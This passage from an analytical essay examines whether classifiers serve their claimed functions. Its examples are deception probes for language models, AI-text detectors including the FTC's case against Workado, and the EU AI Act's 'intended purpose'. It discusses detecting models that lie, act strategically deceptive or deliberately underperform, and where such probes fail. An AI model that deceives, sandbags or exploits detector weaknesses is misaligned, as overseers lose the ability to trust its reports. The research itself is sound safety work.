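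The same problem then arises with other factors that accompany deception, such as role-play, dramatic language or an instruction to lie. To separate deception from ten such factors in every combination, researchers would need to identify all ten and use 2^11, or 2,048, kinds of reply.

A less demanding approach is to test a probe on kinds of lies absent from its training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this with four language models. Its main data counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and then gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. A probe could score well on this data by detecting the instruction. Testing it in three other settings shows whether it relies on features specific to the main data, but it might still rely on something that all the settings share.

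Even a perfectly balanced test set needs correct labels, and to assign a reply to the top or bottom row, researchers have to know what the model intended. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often can't know this. (Chughtai also worked on Apollo's study.) The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

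Some behaviour that looks strategic may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining gets it outside. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to mislead her.

Role-play causes a similar problem. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but surrounded it with descriptions of its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to fool anyone.

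An instruction can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. If Gemini had come to believe this, its claim to be Qwen was honest.

Smith and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet test whether a detector works on strategic deception, though they don't claim that detectors will fail. Cooney and colleagues describe a related circularity in their own approach. To confirm that a model is lying, researchers must detect the lie by some other means, so a test set can contain only lies that are detectable in at least one setting, which may exclude the lies that matter most.

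A test set can therefore show that a probe doesn't track deception, as the translated lies do, but it can't prove that a probe does. Each companion that researchers rule out strengthens the case. If they changed the activity the probe reads, as in the Othello experiment, and the model became more or less deceptive, that would be further evidence. Gupta and colleagues point out that a failed intervention wouldn't show that the probe doesn't track deception, since activity can predict a behaviour without causing it.

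How much of this matters depends on what people use the probe for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe can fulfil the weak hope even if it only tracks something that accompanies lying, as the school filter's word list does at Ashby, and existing probes partly fulfil it. The strong hope requires a probe that detects lying itself, and Cooney and colleagues consider current methods far from good enough for that.

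It would be too early to call the stronger function a phantom, because that requires a reason why no probe could perform it. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that looks up its replies in a huge table. Its lies would share no internal trace, so a probe would have nothing to detect. It is not yet known whether lies in real language models share such a trace.

The evidence so far counts against a single trace for every kind of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested whether one direction in a model's activity marks all deception, and rejected the idea for all four models studied. Probes that used one direction had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more exceeded 0.90. Probes for one kind of deception also failed to transfer to others. The study concludes from this that no universal probe is possible, which is a strong conclusion to draw from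 four models.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes probes trained on role-played deception in a Llama model, then tested on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. A probe restricted to 8 to 15 components of the model's activity did nearly as well in a new setting as a probe trained there. The original training data therefore contained the useful information, but an ordinary probe mixed it with irrelevant patterns. Finding those components required labelled examples from the new setting. Somebody looking for an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have any, so the study also tried having a language model choose the components.

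Deception probes may not yet have detecting deception as a proper function. Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe for each language model, so each set of weights is close to a novel prototype. Researchers do reproduce the method, but so far largely to study it. That will change if companies begin to train probes because they rely on them to approve new models.

### Detectors of AI-written text

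In January 2023, OpenAI released a free classifier for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), OpenAI had fine-tuned a language model on pairs of human-written and AI-written texts about the same topic. On a set of difficult English texts, the classifier flagged 26% of the AI-written ones and 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy".

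The classifier was better than chance, so it worked poorly but was not a phantom. But if 10 of 100 essays were AI-written and the same rates applied, it would flag two or three of those 10 and about eight of the other 90, so roughly three out of four flags would be false. OpenAI had warned people not to use it as their main basis for a decision. Someone who followed that advice might have needed only a weak clue, but a teacher who failed a student because of a flag needed a much better classifier.

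For some texts, no classifier could tell whether a person or an AI wrote them. OpenAI gives the example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which contains no information about its author because it is the same whoever writes it. OpenAI's classifier was usually more reliable on longer texts and was very unreliable on those under 1,000 characters.

It is doubtful that this classifier ever had a proper function on Preston's account. It ran for less than six months as a single web app, and OpenAI released it partly to find out whether imperfect tools of this kind were useful. Its situation is similar to that of the school filter when the filter ran in only one product.

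Workado sold a copy of someone else's classifier. Its AI Content Detector was available by November 2022, and for about a year the company offered a $49 monthly subscription. Workado advertised that the detector was 98.3% accurate and that its training data included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, alleges in its *Complaint* that neither claim held for the texts customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and published it as RoBERTa-academic-detector. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

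The students tested the model on data it hadn't seen in training and published the results. According to the complaint, Workado took its 98.3% figure from their tests on academic text. On non-academic texts, some written by humans and some by AI, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written ones. Workado hadn't run its own tests. It settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*.

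Announcing the settlement in April 2025, the FTC gave the accuracy on general-purpose content as 53% and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint's own figures don't support that comparison. The 53.2% is a true-positive rate, and a coin toss would also flag half of all human texts. If the 74.5% comes from the same test and the test had equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the share s of human texts that the model classified correctly satisfies

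$$\frac{53.2 + s}{2} = 74.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = 95.8$$

Its false-positive rate would then be only 4.2%. The model missed nearly half of the AI-written texts, but its alerts were quite informative, apparently more so than those of OpenAI's classifier.

Workado's detector therefore shows how the same weights can succeed or fail depending on which task they are described as performing. The detector measurably worked at identifying research abstracts written by ChatGPT. It worked poorly at identifying AI-written marketing and fell far short of the advertised 98.3%, but neither function was a phantom.

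Preston would also look at what Workado's customers did with the results. The detector marked sentences in red, orange or green, and Workado promoted it as a way to find sentences that sounded robotic and rewrite them. Its advertisements warned that search engines and professors might penalise text that looked AI-written. For a marketer who wanted to hide their use of AI, using the detector this way would make sense if it could predict whether other people's detectors would flag the text. The marketer would not need it to detect AI text, because they already knew they had used AI. As the complaint describes them, the students' published tests did not measure how well the detector made such predictions.

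### What to do about a classifier that fails

Repair is the right response when one copy is damaged or when something outside the weights is wrong. Cooney and colleagues, for example, corrected the code that sets a probe's threshold. The correction lowered the reported detection rate but made the false alarm rate reliable.

When the weights are at fault but the input and architecture are adequate, developers should retrain the network. InjecGuard shows that this can work, but that a light adjustment may not be enough. Developers who retrain a classifier to raise fewer false alarms need to retest it on real attacks, since the standard method for removing shortcuts made InjecGuard miss an additional tenth of all the attacks in the test.

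A narrower claim is appropriate when a classifier works only under some conditions or can do only a weaker job. Workado could have sold its detector as a tool for identifying research abstracts written by ChatGPT. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends matching each probe to a particular type of deception instead of expecting one probe to detect every type. On Preston's account, though, relabeling a classifier changes its proper function only if people also change how they use it. If customers keep buying an "academic" detector to check marketing copy, and their purchases keep it on sale, checking marketing copy is still part of its proper function.

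A company that narrows a claim about its detector has a reason to tell existing customers, as the FTC required Workado to do. Under the final order, Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has reliable evidence for them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. It can still sell the detector.

Developers should withdraw a classifier whose function is a phantom because its target doesn't exist or its input carries no information about the target. Narrowing the claim about what the classifier does wouldn't help, since the new claim would have to describe a different task. Withdrawal can also make sense for a classifier that works, but poorly, if its mistakes do serious harm and no better version is ready. OpenAI's classifier was in this group, and the company said it was researching other ways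 to establish where a text came from.

A prototype without a proper function needs no public correction, because nobody relies on it yet. The risk is that people will start to rely on it before there is evidence that it works. Smith and colleagues say that developers would need such evidence for a deception detector before taking disruptive steps based on its results, such as pausing a model's deployment. They would need it just as much before deploying a model because the detector found no deception.

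### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

Regulators also have to decide what a classifier is for, and European law bases this on the provider's intentions, which Preston would not do. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops the system and supplies it under their own name. A system's "performance" is its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

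An intended purpose under the Act is close to what we have called a declared function. A classifier has one from the first day of sale, before anyone has used or copied it. So a failed prototype has an intended purpose, which it serves badly, although it has no proper function on Preston's account.

The Act's definition avoids one problem with designers' intentions because it relies on public statements rather than private plans. Sales materials count as well as instructions, so a provider can't advertise a detector for every kind of text and then cite a line in the manual limiting it to research abstracts. The definition also doesn't require the purpose to be achievable. If a company sold a network for measuring qi, measuring qi would be its intended purpose, and its performance would be nil.

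The definition of a "safety component" is an even closer parallel to phantom functions. The Act has long covered components that fulfil a safety function, and under an amendment, a component now does this if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A threat detector in a school's alerting system could therefore "fulfil" a safety function in law without ever having detected a threat. This seems sensible for a regulator, since a component that people trust to protect them most needs checking when it doesn't work.

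Preston's account and the Act differ most in how they treat what users do. Suppose a provider sells a text detector as one clue among several, but most schools buy it to decide by itself which students have cheated. On Preston's account, if their orders keep it in production, deciding such cases is one of its proper functions. Under the Act, this use is at most "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means a use that departs from the intended purpose but that people could be expected to make. It would become part of the intended purpose only if the provider began to specify it.

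The FTC used the same phrase more loosely in the Workado case. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) says that the detector couldn't be 98% accurate "for its intended purpose", and contrasts the academic texts the detector was trained on with the marketing texts that users submitted. Customers' use of the product thus helped to show its purpose. The advertisements indicated the same purpose, so the FTC didn't have to choose between the two kinds of evidence. A regulator would have to choose if a provider responded to complaints by quietly rewriting its instructions while customers kept using the product as before.
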